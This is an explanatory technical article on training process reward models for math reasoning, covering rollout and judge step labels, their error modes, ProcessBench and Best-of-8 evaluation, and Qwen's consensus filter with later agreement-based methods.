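# Consensus filtering and noise-robust training for automatically labelled reasoning steps

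## Automatic step labels, their errors, and how a repair is measured

A process reward model (PRM) scores the correctness of each step in a written solution. It returns a number between 0 and 1 for each step, based on the problem and the solution up to that step. An outcome reward model instead gives the whole solution a single score. PRMs matter mostly for language models that solve mathematical problems in writing, because a solution may have ten or more steps and one error can make every later step wrong. Developers use the scores to pick the best of several sampled solutions or to guide a search step by step. The scores can also serve as a reward signal for training the solving model.

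A PRM learns from reasoning steps labelled right or wrong. The best-known human-labelled set is PRM800K, which OpenAI published in 2023. Its labellers marked the steps of model-written solutions to competition problems from the MATH dataset. Human labelling is slow and expensive, so many later PRMs have learned from software-generated labels, a large share of which are wrong.

### Rollout labels and judge labels

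A rollout label comes from sampling (the papers call the procedure Monte Carlo estimation). A language model, the completer, receives the problem and the solution up to the step in question, and writes several continuations through to a final answer. A program compares each final answer with the known one. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, give the two usual ways of turning that comparison into a label. With K continuations whose final answers are a₁ to a_K, and a known answer a*, they are

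$$y_{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}(a_k = a^*), \qquad y_{\text{hard}} = \max_{k}\, \mathbb{1}(a_k = a^*)$$

where the symbol 𝟙 stands for 1 if the answers match and 0 if they do not. The soft label is thus the share of continuations that end correctly. The hard label is 1 if at least one of them does.

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), Zhang, Zheng and colleagues on Alibaba's Qwen team took about 500,000 problems with known answers and sampled six to eight solutions to each. They split the solutions into steps at the blank lines and ran eight continuations from each step, so a solution of eight steps can need 64 continuations.

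A judge label comes from asking a language model directly whether a step is correct. Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general model with 72 billion parameters, a problem and a finished solution. They told it to analyse each paragraph in turn, recalculating where useful, and to stop at the first error. The prompt contained no reference answer, so the label's accuracy depends on the model's own mathematical ability.

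A judge label is an opinion about the step, while a rollout label estimates how likely the completer is to succeed from there, which reinforcement learning calls a value. Zhang and colleagues trace much of the trouble with rollout labels to this mismatch. Whether a step is sound doesn't depend on which model continues from it, but its rollout label does.

### One solution, eight continuations per step

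In an invented example, a model is asked how many ways eight identical coins can be divided among three children if each child gets at least one. The answer is 21. The model writes a four-step solution, and a completer that is weak at counting writes eight continuations from each step.

| Step | In truth | Continuations that reach 21 | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Give each child one coin, which leaves five. | correct | 3 of 8 | 0.375 | 1 |
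| 2. Count the non-negative whole-number solutions of a + b + c = 5. | correct | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 3. There are C(7,2) = 42 of them. | wrong, C(7,2) is 21 | 4 of 8 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 4. The answer is 42. | follows from the error | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |

Step 2 is an underestimation, a correct step labelled wrong because the completer failed later. All eight continuations list the cases by hand and miscount. Step 3 is an overestimation, a wrong step labelled correct because the completer repaired it. By this point the solution contains the right formula and an arithmetic error, and half of the continuations recalculate 7 × 6 / 2 and get 21. Xie and colleagues call these errors false negatives and false positives, respectively. Soft labels can also be misleading, since the wrong step here has the highest soft label of the four.

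With hard labels, sampling more continuations makes it less likely that a correct step is marked wrong, but more likely that a wrong step is marked correct. If a continuation from step 2 succeeds one time in five, eight continuations all fail with probability 0.8⁸, about 17%, and 32 almost never all fail. If a completer repairs a wrong step one time in twenty, that step gets a hard label of 1 about 34% of the time with eight continuations and about 81% of the time with 32. Zhang and colleagues note that for soft labels, extra continuations reduce the variance of the estimate, but they take a lot of computation and still include right answers reached from wrong steps.

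Xie and colleagues compared hard rollout labels with the human labels on the PRM800K test set, using seven completers from the Qwen2.5 family, and found accuracies between 61.0% and 66.5%. A larger completer did not help much. The general model with 32 billion parameters reached 63.1%, while a mathematics model with 1.5 billion reached 66.5%. A strong completer reaches the right answer more often from sound steps, but it also does so more often from unsound steps, by repairing them.

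### From labels to training

Most PRMs learn by minimising the cross-entropy loss. For a solution of T steps with labels y_t and PRM scores r_t it is

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[\, y_t \log r_t + (1-y_t)\log(1-r_t) \,\right]$$

Each term is smallest when the score equals the label. Xie and colleagues write the loss for both hard and soft labels. Zhang and colleagues used it only for hard labels and trained on soft labels with squared error.

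Before training, developers usually cut the solution after its first error, the earliest step labelled 0. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) explains that it can be unclear whether the steps after an error are right or wrong. If a step finds x = 2 where x should be 3, for example, the next steps may follow every rule of algebra but still rest on a false value. Zhang and colleagues therefore dropped every step after the first 0.

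In the coin problem, this convention keeps step 1 with a label of 1 and step 2 with a label of 0, and discards the rest. The training data now put the first error at step 2, although it is actually at step 3. If a single continuation from step 2 had succeeded, the hard labels would have been 1, 1, 1, 0, and the first error would have moved to step 4. Underestimation therefore places the error too early and overestimation places it too late, and a single sample out of eight can change the result.

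If a PRM already scores steps 1 and 2 at 0.9, as it should, step 1 contributes −ln 0.9, about 0.11, to the loss. Step 2, which is wrongly labelled as incorrect, contributes −ln 0.1, about 2.30. The wrong label therefore accounts for some 96% of the loss on this solution, and training lowers the score of a sound step.

### ProcessBench

ProcessBench, which Zheng and colleagues released in December 2024, is the standard test of whether a PRM can find errors, which is a separate matter from how clean its labels are. It contains 3,400 solutions by twelve language models to problems from GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MATH, and two olympiad-level sources, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. For each solution, the PRM must either identify the first wrong step or report that there is none, and it gets no credit for picking a nearby step.

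Experts with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics set the reference labels. Three experts labelled each solution, and if they disagreed, more joined until three agreed or five had labelled it. About 30% of the solutions were discarded, mostly because the experts did not agree. The first three experts had agreed on only 47.8% of the remaining Omni-MATH solutions that contained errors. Some of the reference labels are probably wrong too, as Zheng and colleagues concede, and the hardest solutions may be missing.

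The score is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, one on flawed solutions and one on flawless ones. Zhang and colleagues trained a PRM with seven billion parameters on Math-Shepherd, an open set of about 440,000 solutions with rollout labels. On OlympiadBench it found the first error in 7.4% of flawed solutions and passed 93.8% of flawless ones:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 7.4 \times 93.8}{7.4 + 93.8} = 13.7$$

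The arithmetic mean of the two accuracies would be 50.6, which looks respectable even though the model passes nearly everything. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower accuracy, so it is also low for a model that rejects most correct solutions. EurusPRM-Stage1, another open PRM, located 23.9% of the errors on the same problems but passed only 19.8% of the flawless solutions, for an F1 of 21.7. The overall ProcessBench score is the unweighted average of F1 over the four sources, so the 400 GSM8K solutions count as much as the 1,000 from each of the others.

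Some PRMs return a score with no natural boundary between right and wrong, so someone has to choose a threshold, and that choice can shift the result. Zheng and colleagues used the threshold that gave the best F1 on GSM8K for all problems, but it may suit olympiad problems poorly.

Scores have risen since the benchmark appeared. The best PRM in the 2024 paper, which Zheng and colleagues trained on PRM800K, averaged 56.5. In 2025 Zhang and colleagues reached 73.5 with a seven-billion-parameter PRM and 78.3 with a 72-billion-parameter one. The larger model still scored highest among the 13 PRMs tested in *LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) reports 75.8 for a newer PRM with 14 billion parameters, which has an advantage over ordinary PRMs because its input includes the steps after the one it scores. The paper claims a lead of 5.4 points over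 strong baselines, which matches the gap to a model at 70.4, but the same table lists another model at 74.3 and omits the one at 78.3.

Judges have improved faster. Sun and colleagues prompted general models to name the first error, with extended reasoning switched on. Gemini-3.8-flash scored 84.4, DeepSeek-v3.2 scored 81.0 and GPT-5.5 scored 80.1. Even Qwen3-8B, a small open model, scored 75.7, compared with 59.3 without extended reasoning. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the judge behind the 2025 labels, scored 61.2. It found only 38.7% of the errors in flawed OlympiadBench solutions, so its labels miss most errors on hard problems. The 2025 findings about judge labels therefore rest on a rather lenient judge, and repeating the work with a 2026 model might well give a different answer.

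These figures come from different papers and are not exactly comparable. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, for instance, scored 58.0 when Zheng and colleagues took a majority vote over eight answers, and 52.6 when Sun and colleagues averaged three runs. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 87.9 in the 2024 paper, more than Gemini-3.8-flash did in 2026, but the set-ups differ so much that this is only weak evidence that o1-mini is better at the task.

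### Best-of-8, and why it disagrees

The older test, Best-of-8, measures how useful a PRM is in practice. A solving model samples eight solutions to a problem, the PRM scores them, and the test records whether the top-scoring solution has the right final answer. Zhang and colleagues sampled from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on seven sets of problems and ranked the solutions by the product of their step scores. For comparison, a majority vote over the eight final answers was right 66.2% of the time, and at least one of the eight was right in 74.7% of cases, which is the ceiling for any PRM.

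Best-of-8 checks only final answers, and a correct answer can follow from flawed reasoning. Zhang and colleagues had people inspect solutions with correct answers from the same solving model, and found flawed steps in 5.1% of them on GSM8K, 11.9% on MATH, 27.4% on OlympiadBench and 43.4% on Omni-MATH. A PRM should give such solutions low scores, but doing so lowers its Best-of-8 result whenever the solution it prefers has a wrong answer, while a PRM that misses the flaw is not penalised.

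To measure the effect, Zhang and colleagues selected the ProcessBench solutions that have a correct answer but a flawed step, and checked how often PRMs trained on different labels found the error.

| Training labels | Solutions in training | Flawed step found, answer correct | Best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout labels, Math-Shepherd | 440,000 | 3.8% | 64.3% |
| Rollout labels, Qwen team's own | 860,000 | 22.2% | 65.9% |
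| Judge labels, same solutions | 860,000 | 26.2% | 65.3% |
| Human labels, PRM800K | 264,000 | 38.2% | 64.9% |

The PRM trained with human labels found the most errors by a wide margin but came third of four on Best-of-8. In this table, a PRM's Best-of-8 score is a poor guide to whether it can find errors. Zhang and colleagues make the stronger claim that the trends are completely opposite. That holds for the lower three rows, but the Math-Shepherd model came last on both tests.

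The detection figures also need some care because they average four sources equally, and GSM8K contributes only seven of the 521 solutions. Finding the error in one more or one fewer GSM8K solution changes the average by 3.6 points, nearly the whole gap between the judge labels and the Qwen team's own rollout labels. The gap between human labels and Math-Shepherd remains under any weighting. Over all 521 solutions, the PRM trained on human labels found about 33% of the errors, and the one trained on Math-Shepherd found about 4%.

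On Best-of-8, the four PRMs score within 1.6 points of each other, and all fall below the majority vote. Differences of that size can come from the scoring rule alone. When Zhang and colleagues ranked solutions by their lowest step score instead of the product of the step scores, the PRM trained on human labels rose from 64.9% to 65.6%. Using only the last step's score raised the Math-Shepherd model from 64.3% to 65.4%. They argue that last-step scoring suits rollout labels because the last step's estimate of success already reflects the whole solution.

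A PRM can also do well on Best-of-8 by behaving like an outcome reward model. Zhang and colleagues located the lowest step score in the solutions each PRM selected. For four open PRMs, it fell on the final step, which contains the answer, in more than 40% of cases, and for EurusPRM-Stage1 in 54.6%. They interpreted this as a shift from judging steps to judging answers. However, the pattern is not a reliable sign of bad labels. Their own PRM trained on Math-Shepherd gave the final step the lowest score in only 9.8% of cases, even though it found only 3.8% of the errors.

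### Recovery over a noisy baseline

ProcessBench is thus the better test of a label repair, but its scores also depend on the base model and the amount of training data, so a high score alone does not show that the repair worked. Recovery isolates the effect of the repair. It is the gain over a noisy baseline, meaning the same base model trained on the same kind of data with uncorrected rollout labels. In such a comparison by Xie and colleagues, a PRM scored 30.4 on ProcessBench with raw rollout labels from 128,000 solutions and 57.4 after their corrections, a recovery of 27 points.

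Noisy baselines differ widely even within one model family. Seven-billion-parameter PRMs built on Qwen2.5-Math scored 28.9 when trained on Math-Shepherd's 440,000 solutions, 40.1 on 860,000 solutions from Zhang and colleagues, and 40.2 on three million from the same team. A repaired PRM scoring 50 would show a recovery of about 21 points over the lowest baseline but only about 10 over the highest, so a recovery figure means little without the size and source of the baseline's training data. Increasing the data from 860,000 to three million solutions added only 0.1 points, so at that scale adding more labels with the same faults no longer compensated for those faults.

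Many repairs use a second model as judge, which adds that model's knowledge of mathematics to the training data along with its corrections. A matched baseline does not separate these two effects, so an experiment also needs a PRM trained on the judge's labels alone.

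## Qwen's consensus filter: keeping solutions where rollouts and a judge agree

The consensus filter reduces labelling errors by adding a second model as a judge. Zhang and colleagues introduced it in 2025 and used it to train two openly released PRMs, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B. Every solution gets a rollout label and a judge label, and is used for training only if both labels put the first error at the same step. One experiment in the paper also trains a PRM on the judge's labels alone, so the benefit of agreement can be separated from the benefit of the judge.

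### From problem to training example

To get varied solutions to each problem, Zhang and colleagues mixed outputs from two generations of mathematics models, Qwen2-Math-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct, in versions with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters. A Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct model of the corresponding size then wrote the eight continuations for each step. They treated the first step with a hard label of 0 as the first error.

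Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct then judged the same solutions. It stopped at the first paragraph where it found an error, so when it judged a solution incorrect, the last paragraph it analysed was the position of the first error.

Each solution now has two labels, each giving either the number of the first wrong step or "no error". The filter keeps a solution in the training set only if the labels match. Otherwise it discards the whole solution, including any early steps that both methods label as correct. For example, if the rollouts put the first error at step 5 and the judge puts it at step 7, the filter discards steps 1 to 4 along with the rest, even though both methods label them as correct.

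In the coin problem, the rollouts place the first error at step 2, which is sound, because all eight continuations from it failed. A judge that recalculates C(7,2) would correctly place the error at step 3. Because they disagree, the filter would discard the solution, which keeps the wrong label out of the PRM's training data but also removes a useful example of an arithmetic slip. The filter would keep the solution with the right label only if at least one continuation from step 2 succeeded, all eight from step 3 failed, and the judge identified the slip.

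Zhang and colleagues started training from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct or its 72-billion-parameter counterpart. They replaced the part of the model that predicts the next word with two small layers that output a single score, and computed the cross-entropy loss at the end of each step using hard labels.

### Why agreement makes labels more accurate

Suppose rollouts and a judge each label a step as correct or incorrect. Suppose also that rollouts are right 80% of the time, the judge is right 85% of the time, and their errors are independent. Both are right in 0.80 × 0.85 = 68% of cases, and both are wrong in 0.20 × 0.15 = 3%. Because there are only two possible labels, they also agree whenever both are wrong, so they agree in 71% of cases. When they agree, they are right in 0.68 / 0.71 of cases, or about 96%.

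Independence does much of the work here. Let e₁ and e₂ be the two error rates and b the share of cases in which both labellers are wrong. Both are right in 1 − e₁ − e₂ + b of cases, where the b is added back because subtracting the two error rates removes the overlap twice. This gives

$$\text{agreement} = 1 - e_1 - e_2 + 2b, \qquad \text{accuracy when they agree} = \frac{1 - e_1 - e_2 + b}{1 - e_1 - e_2 + 2b}$$

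| Both wrong together | They agree | Right when they agree |
|---|---|---|
| 3% (independent errors) | 71% | 96% |
| 10% | 85% | 88% |
| 15% (the most possible) | 95% | 84% |

As the two labellers' errors overlap more, they agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that the labels are correct, so a high agreement rate doesn't prove that they are. Once both are wrong in more than about 14% of cases, the agreed labels are less accurate than the judge's unfiltered labels.

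*What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) proves a related result, that a majority vote can be wrong only where at least half of the voters share an error. It also shows that, for yes-or-no labels, scoring a classifier by its agreement with the majority rewards it for sharing the majority's mistakes. The completer and the judge in the Qwen pipeline probably share some errors, since they belong to the same family of models and a problem that is too hard for one will often be too hard for the other. Zhang and colleagues do not report how often both were wrong together or how accurate the surviving labels were.

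The calculation also leaves out that the first error can be at any step. A solution of eight steps has nine possible labels, one for each step and one for "no error", so two wrong labels need not match. If wrong labels were spread evenly over the other eight options, the independent labellers above would make the same mistake in about 0.4% of cases, and the labels they agreed on would be right 99.5% of the time.

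In practice, however, the labellers' mistakes tend to fall on the same wrong label, "no error", because the completer can repair an error and the judge can overlook it. In a hypothetical set of 100 flawed solutions, each labeller finds the error in 50, passes 40 as correct and picks a wrong step in 10. If the labellers err independently, they agree on the right step in 25 solutions and on "no error" in 16, and they rarely pick the same wrong step. The filter keeps about 41 solutions, and 16 of them (39%) train the PRM to treat a flawed solution as correct. Agreement on a particular step is therefore much better evidence that the label is right than agreement that there is no error.

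Because the correct answer is known, the filter rarely accepts a solution with a wrong final answer as error-free. Continuations from the last step of such a solution nearly always repeat the wrong answer, so the rollouts mark an error somewhere, and the filter discards the solution if the judge finds none. Flawed solutions that end in the right answer have no such safeguard, and they are common on olympiad problems.

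The share of solutions that survive also limits how accurate the two labellers can have been. In the paper's first experiment, the filter kept about 350,000 of 860,000 solutions, or 41%, so both labels were right on at most 41%. If the labellers have accuracies p₁ and p₂, both are right on at least p₁ + p₂ − 1 of the solutions, however their errors overlap. The two accuracies therefore sum to at most 1.41 and average at most about 70%. Accuracies of 80% and 85% are too high for locating first errors in these solutions, because two labellers that accurate would agree on at least 65% of them.

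### The matched comparison on 860,000 solutions

For this experiment, Zhang and colleagues labelled the same 860,000 solutions twice, once with rollouts and once with the judge. The table compares the resulting PRMs with the one trained on PRM800K. Zhang and colleagues report the filtered PRM's average score but not its scores for each source.

| Training labels | Solutions in training | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average F1 |
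|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| Judge | 860,000 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| Rollouts and judge agree | 350,000 | – | – | – | – | 46.3 |
| Human (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

The consensus filter scored 6.2 points above the noisy baseline, and the judge alone scored 6.4 points above it. A 0.2-point gap between two training runs is too small to be meaningful, so in this experiment requiring agreement with the rollouts added no accuracy over using the judge alone.

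Zhang and colleagues present the result as a gain in data efficiency, since the filtered PRM matched the judge-labelled one with 40% of the data. The smaller dataset shortens training, but labelling takes more compute. All 860,000 solutions need a full set of rollouts and a judge's verdict before filtering, while the judge-labelled PRM needs no rollouts.

Even whether the filter reduced the data needed is uncertain, because the paper includes no PRM trained on a random 350,000 of the judge-labelled solutions. Such a model might also have scored about 46, which would mean that random sampling worked as well as the filter. This is plausible because the rollout-labelled PRMs barely improved between 860,000 and three million solutions.

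Which kind of label produced the better PRM depended on the source of the problems. On OlympiadBench, the PRM trained on rollout labels found 12.7% of the errors and passed only 41.3% of the flawless solutions. Rejecting so many sound solutions is consistent with the completer having failed on many sound steps of hard problems. The PRM trained on judge labels found 24.7% of the errors and passed 97.1% of the flawless solutions. On GSM8K, rollout labels produced the better PRM, which found 62.3% of the errors, compared with 44.0% for judge labels.

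A good combination might use the rollout labels on easy problems and the judge's labels on hard ones. The filter can't do that, because it only removes solutions and never chooses between conflicting labels.

The PRM trained on human labels scored ten points higher than the next best, with the smallest training set. Its labels cover only MATH problems, but it still scored highest on both olympiad sources. This comparison is less controlled than the others because PRM800K, the human-labelled set, contains different solutions, which may explain part of the gap.

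### The larger experiment, and twenty unexplained points

The same filter produced a much larger gain in a second experiment. Zhang and colleagues labelled three million solutions with rollouts, and the filter kept 1.5 million. With hard labels, F1 rose from 40.2 to 66.5, and best-of-8 accuracy reached 67.2%, one point above the majority vote. With soft labels, the gain was much smaller, and F1 reached 49.3.

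The filtered PRM from the first experiment scored 46.3, about twenty points lower, although it used the same judge and the same rule for keeping solutions. Zhang and colleagues do not comment on the gap, and nothing in the appendices accounts for it. The appendices give detailed scores for the unfiltered PRMs but not for either filtered one.

Size is one possible explanation, since the second filtered set is more than four times as large. Extra data did not help with raw rollout labels, but noise can hide the benefit of more data. *SCAN* (Ding, Shi et al., 2025) found that a PRM trained on raw rollout labels soon overfitted to the errors, while one trained on denoised labels kept improving as data were added. Size is a less convincing explanation for the judge-labelled PRM's result, since that PRM was trained on 860,000 solutions and still reached only 46.5.

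The smaller set's 860,000 solutions also came only from Qwen2-Math-Instruct, while the larger set includes some from the newer Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct. This wider mix may help on ProcessBench, whose solutions come from twelve models. The two labellers agreed on 50% of solutions in the larger set and 41% in the smaller one, which suggests that the larger set's solutions were easier to label.

These explanations could all be partly right, and the paper offers no way to choose between them. More importantly, it has no PRM trained on judge labels for the full three million solutions. In the smaller experiment, training on judge labels accounted for the entire gain. Without that control at full scale, the 26.3 points measure the combined effect of the judge and the filter, and the filter's share could be anywhere from nothing to most of it.

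The released seven-billion-parameter PRM scored 73.5, seven points more than the 66.5 in the experiment, although Zhang and colleagues describe essentially the same recipe for both. Ding and colleagues list the released model with 1.5 million training samples. The difference in scores may come from training settings that Zhang and colleagues do not describe.

### Does the filter distil its judge?

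Ding and colleagues object that training with such a judge "essentially distills the error-detection ability of large models" into smaller ones. Distillation means training a small model to reproduce the output of a large one. On this view, the improvement comes from the judge's existing ability to find errors, and the filter does little to clean rollout labels.

Ding and colleagues cite evidence that only large models judge well. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which the smaller Qwen PRM was initialized from, scored 19.9 on ProcessBench when prompted as a judge, while Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scored 61.2. They therefore show the Qwen PRM for reference but leave it out of their direct comparisons.

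The released PRMs scored 73.5 and 78.3, which is 12 and 17 points above the judge. A model that merely copied the judge should not outscore it, so these results are evidence that the PRMs did more than copy. The strength of that evidence depends on why they scored higher.

| | Errors found, judge | Errors found, 7B PRM | Flawless passed, judge | Flawless passed, 7B PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 62.8% | 72.0% | 96.9% | 96.4% |
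| MATH | 46.3% | 68.0% | 93.1% | 90.4% |
| OlympiadBench | 38.7% | 55.7% | 92.6% | 85.5% |
| Omni-MATH | 36.6% | 55.2% | 90.9% | 83.0% |

The PRM finds many more errors but rejects more correct solutions, especially on the olympiad sources. Its average over all eight accuracies is about 6 points higher than the judge's, half its lead in F1. The rest of the lead comes from the harmonic mean used in F1, which favors the PRM because it accepts fewer solutions than the judge, which passes nearly everything.

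Some of that balance may also come from tuning a PRM's threshold on the GSM8K problems, since a prompted judge returns a verdict and has no threshold to tune. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) also uses those problems to choose the method of turning scores into verdicts, which favours PRMs a little more.

The seven-billion-parameter PRM still leads the judge on Best-of-8, a test without thresholds. The PRM chose a correct answer 67.6% of the time. Zhang and colleagues also had the judge pick solutions in two ways. It chose a correct answer 65.5% of the time when it ranked solutions by their share of correct steps, and 66.6% when it compared them in pairs in a knockout tournament.

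So the student is somewhat better than its judge, but distillation alone can produce such a lead. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) trains a PRM from a language model's own evaluations, without human step labels. The trained PRM beat the prompted judge on every source in ProcessBench, by 8 F1 points on GSM8K and up to 14 on OlympiadBench. A likely reason is that individual verdicts contain random errors, and a model trained on very many verdicts learns the pattern behind them and averages out many of the errors.

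A PRM is not guaranteed to outperform the judge, either. In the matched comparison, the PRM trained on 860,000 judge labels scored 46.5, almost 15 points below the judge. It was even more lenient than the judge, finding 24.7% of the errors on OlympiadBench compared with the judge's 38.7%.

A stronger judge can make the rollouts unnecessary. In *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025) used QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Qwen team, to label solutions to 100,000 problems. A PRM trained on those labels scored about 67, roughly what Zhang and colleagues got from 1.5 million filtered solutions. After further training on 563,000 more solutions labelled by the same judge, it reached 75.0, slightly above the released Qwen PRM of the same size but below QwQ-32B's own score of 81.6.

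The result shows that a PRM can reach this level by distillation with no rollouts, as we would expect if the objection were right. It doesn't prove that rollouts are useless alongside a weaker judge, because the two papers use different problems and solutions, and QwQ-32B is a far better judge than Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct.

"Distils" understates what goes into the filter, because the rollouts add information from outside the judge. They use the known answer, which the judge never sees, and they remove solutions with wrong answers that the judge had passed. However, the only matched comparison shows no sign that this information improved the PRM.

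### Which solutions the filter discards

Zhang and colleagues do not report the difficulty of the discarded solutions, but many of them are probably hard. Ding and colleagues compared rollout labels from four Llama and Qwen completers with the human labels on ProcessBench, and measured how often each completer solved a problem in 16 attempts. Labels that placed the first error too early were concentrated on problems that the completer rarely solved, and correct labels were concentrated on problems that it usually solved.

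The filter can discard most flawless solutions to hard problems. Suppose a completer tries eight continuations from each of a solution's first seven steps. If each continuation succeeds half the time, every step has at least one success in about 97% of flawless solutions. If each succeeds only one time in five, that figure falls to about 28%. The rollouts then wrongly indicate an error in most flawless solutions, the judge usually finds none, and the filter discards them because the two disagree.

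Flawed solutions to hard problems are often dropped or mislabelled for a different reason. The judge misses most of their errors, finding only 36.6% on Omni-MATH compared with 62.8% on GSM8K. Running the filter on ProcessBench would therefore keep at most 36.6% of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions with the right label, however good the rollouts were.

The filter also discards solutions to some easy problems. For the more capable Qwen completers, Ding and colleagues found that labels placing the error too late were concentrated on problems the completer usually solved, because a strong completer repairs the mistake. If the judge catches the mistake, its label differs from the completer's, and the filter discards a solution that the judge had labelled correctly.

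This loss grows as judges improve. With the independent accuracies used earlier, 80% for rollouts and 85% for the judge, the two disagree on 29% of cases, and the judge is right in 59% of those. If the judge's accuracy rises to 95%, they disagree on 23%, and the judge is right in 83% of those. Filtering would still raise label accuracy from the judge's 95% to almost 99%, but the judge would have labelled most of the removed cases correctly, and many of them would be hard. Since the best judges of 2026 score above 80 on ProcessBench, the case for discarding every disagreement is weaker now than in 2025.

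The released seven-billion-parameter PRM's scores show no clear sign that losing hard solutions damaged it. It scored 67.5 on OlympiadBench and 66.3 on Omni-MATH, compared with 50.7 and 44.3 for the PRM trained on human labels. Its F1 was 16 points lower on Omni-MATH than on GSM8K, a smaller drop than the other model's 24 points. A PRM that had kept the hard solutions with correct labels might still have done better.

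The weakness predicted above, flawed solutions that both labellers pass, is easier to see in solutions that have a correct answer but a flawed step. Zhang and colleagues tested the released PRMs on such solutions from ProcessBench. Averaged over the four sources, the smaller model found the error in 53.9% of them and the larger one in 58.1%. Both did better than the model trained on human labels, which found 38.2%, but even the larger model missed about four in ten.

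### Replication and later uses of agreement

Nobody has been able to repeat the experiment exactly, because the Qwen team's training data are not public, as Duan and colleagues note. They also mistakenly write that the filter removes 40% of the data. In the 860,000-solution experiment, it kept about 40% and removed about 60%.

*ScalePRM* (2025) keeps the idea of agreement but drops the rollouts. It collects repeated verdicts from a judge and takes a vote on each step. It also checks label accuracy directly, which the Qwen paper does not. The researchers labelled 788 steps from 75 solutions themselves, without seeing the automatic labels. The votes matched their labels on 89% of the steps, compared with 76% for a single verdict. The sample is small and the researchers were checking their own method, but the improvement in the labels is large. The resulting PRM scored 67.5 on ProcessBench.

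*FAPO* (2025) uses a stricter rule that is closer to the Qwen filter. It samples three judgements of each solution and keeps the solution only if all three place the errors at exactly the same positions. This removes verdicts that vary by chance, but three samples from one model will often make the same mistake, which the rule can't detect. The paper partly accounts for this by training with a softened reward signal, intended to tolerate subtle errors that the teacher missed.

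Agreement can also serve as a graded score. *DC-W2S* (2026) trains PRMs for reasoning in biology, where expert labels for individual steps are scarce. Several labellers mark each step 0 or 1, and the step's reliability is one minus the variance of those marks. A step scores 1 if the labellers are unanimous and 0.75 if they split evenly. A second measure is whether the labellers also agree on similar steps. Training then treats steps differently according to their reliability, whereas the Qwen filter rejects a whole solution over a single disagreement.

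## Checking labels with several judge prompts, known answers and executed code

The Qwen filter checks labels against a single verdict from one judge, which isn't given the known answer and does arithmetic in text without running code. Later methods relax one or more of these limits. An extra check improves the labels only if it catches errors that the first check misses. Testing this requires a comparison with a PRM trained without the extra check, which few of the papers include.

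### Several prompts and several judges

AURORA, a labelling framework from 2025, labels steps without rollouts. Five models wrote solutions to problems from NuminaMath, a large public collection of competition problems. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, also the judge in the Qwen filter, divided each solution into steps and judged them under three differently worded prompts. AURORA can combine the verdicts by majority vote or by averaging. It trains its PRM, Universal-PRM-7B, on the averages as soft labels.

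Asking the judge in several ways can catch mistakes caused by the wording of one prompt or by chance in its answer. It can't catch a mistake the judge makes under every wording. FAPO's repeated samples from one model have the same limit.

The developers compared the judge's verdicts with human labels on UniversalBench, their own test set. Individual prompts scored between 75.6 and 76.9 F1, and the majority vote scored 76.5, slightly below the best single prompt. A majority vote of three independent judges, each right 76% of the time, would be right about 85% of the time. F1 differs from accuracy, but voting gained so little that the prompts seem to fail mostly on the same steps. ScalePRM's vote over repeated verdicts helped much more, though on a small sample.

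Averaging scored 80.0, higher than voting, but the reason is unclear. With three yes-or-no verdicts, averaging with a threshold of one half gives the same result as a majority vote, so the extra points must come from a different threshold or from verdicts with more than two grades. This judge passes too many flawed steps, so a stricter threshold would suit it. Marking a step wrong after one "no" out of three, for example, would let fewer errors through.

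All of these scores are for the judge's labels, not for a PRM trained on them. AURORA does not report a PRM trained on labels from a single prompt, so it is unknown how much of Universal-PRM-7B's accuracy comes from using several prompts.

Using different models as judges is a more direct way to avoid shared mistakes. In *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, Chen, Wang and colleagues relabelled solutions from PRM800K and Math-Shepherd and kept only the steps where several language models agreed on the location of the error. Two models are less likely to share a weakness than two prompts to one model, though models with similar training data will still share some.

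Chen and colleagues then trained PRMs on 400,000 examples from each of three datasets: their filtered set, PRM800K and Math-Shepherd. The PRM trained on the filtered set chose correct answers most often when picking among sampled solutions. This comparison doesn't isolate the filter's effect, because the filtered set also mixes two sources and has new labels, and Chen and colleagues did not train a PRM on the same mixture without the filter. The filter's strictness is also hard to judge. The filtered set has about 1.2 million examples, nearly the sum of the 800,000 and 445,000 reported for its sources, but the 800,000 appears to count steps and the 445,000 whole solutions.

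### Showing the correct answer

AURORA also adds reverse verification, which means checking the steps with access to the correct final answer. The PRM receives that answer along with the problem and the solution in only half of the training examples, so that it can also score solutions to problems with no known answer.

The known answer is most useful when a solution ends in the wrong result, because the solution must then contain an error. In the coin problem, the mismatch between the correct answer, 21, and the solution's answer, 42, gives the judge good reason to recalculate C(7,2). But the known answer doesn't show where the error is. Like rollouts, it also doesn't help detect errors in a solution that ends with the correct result, and it may even make the judge more likely to pass such a solution.

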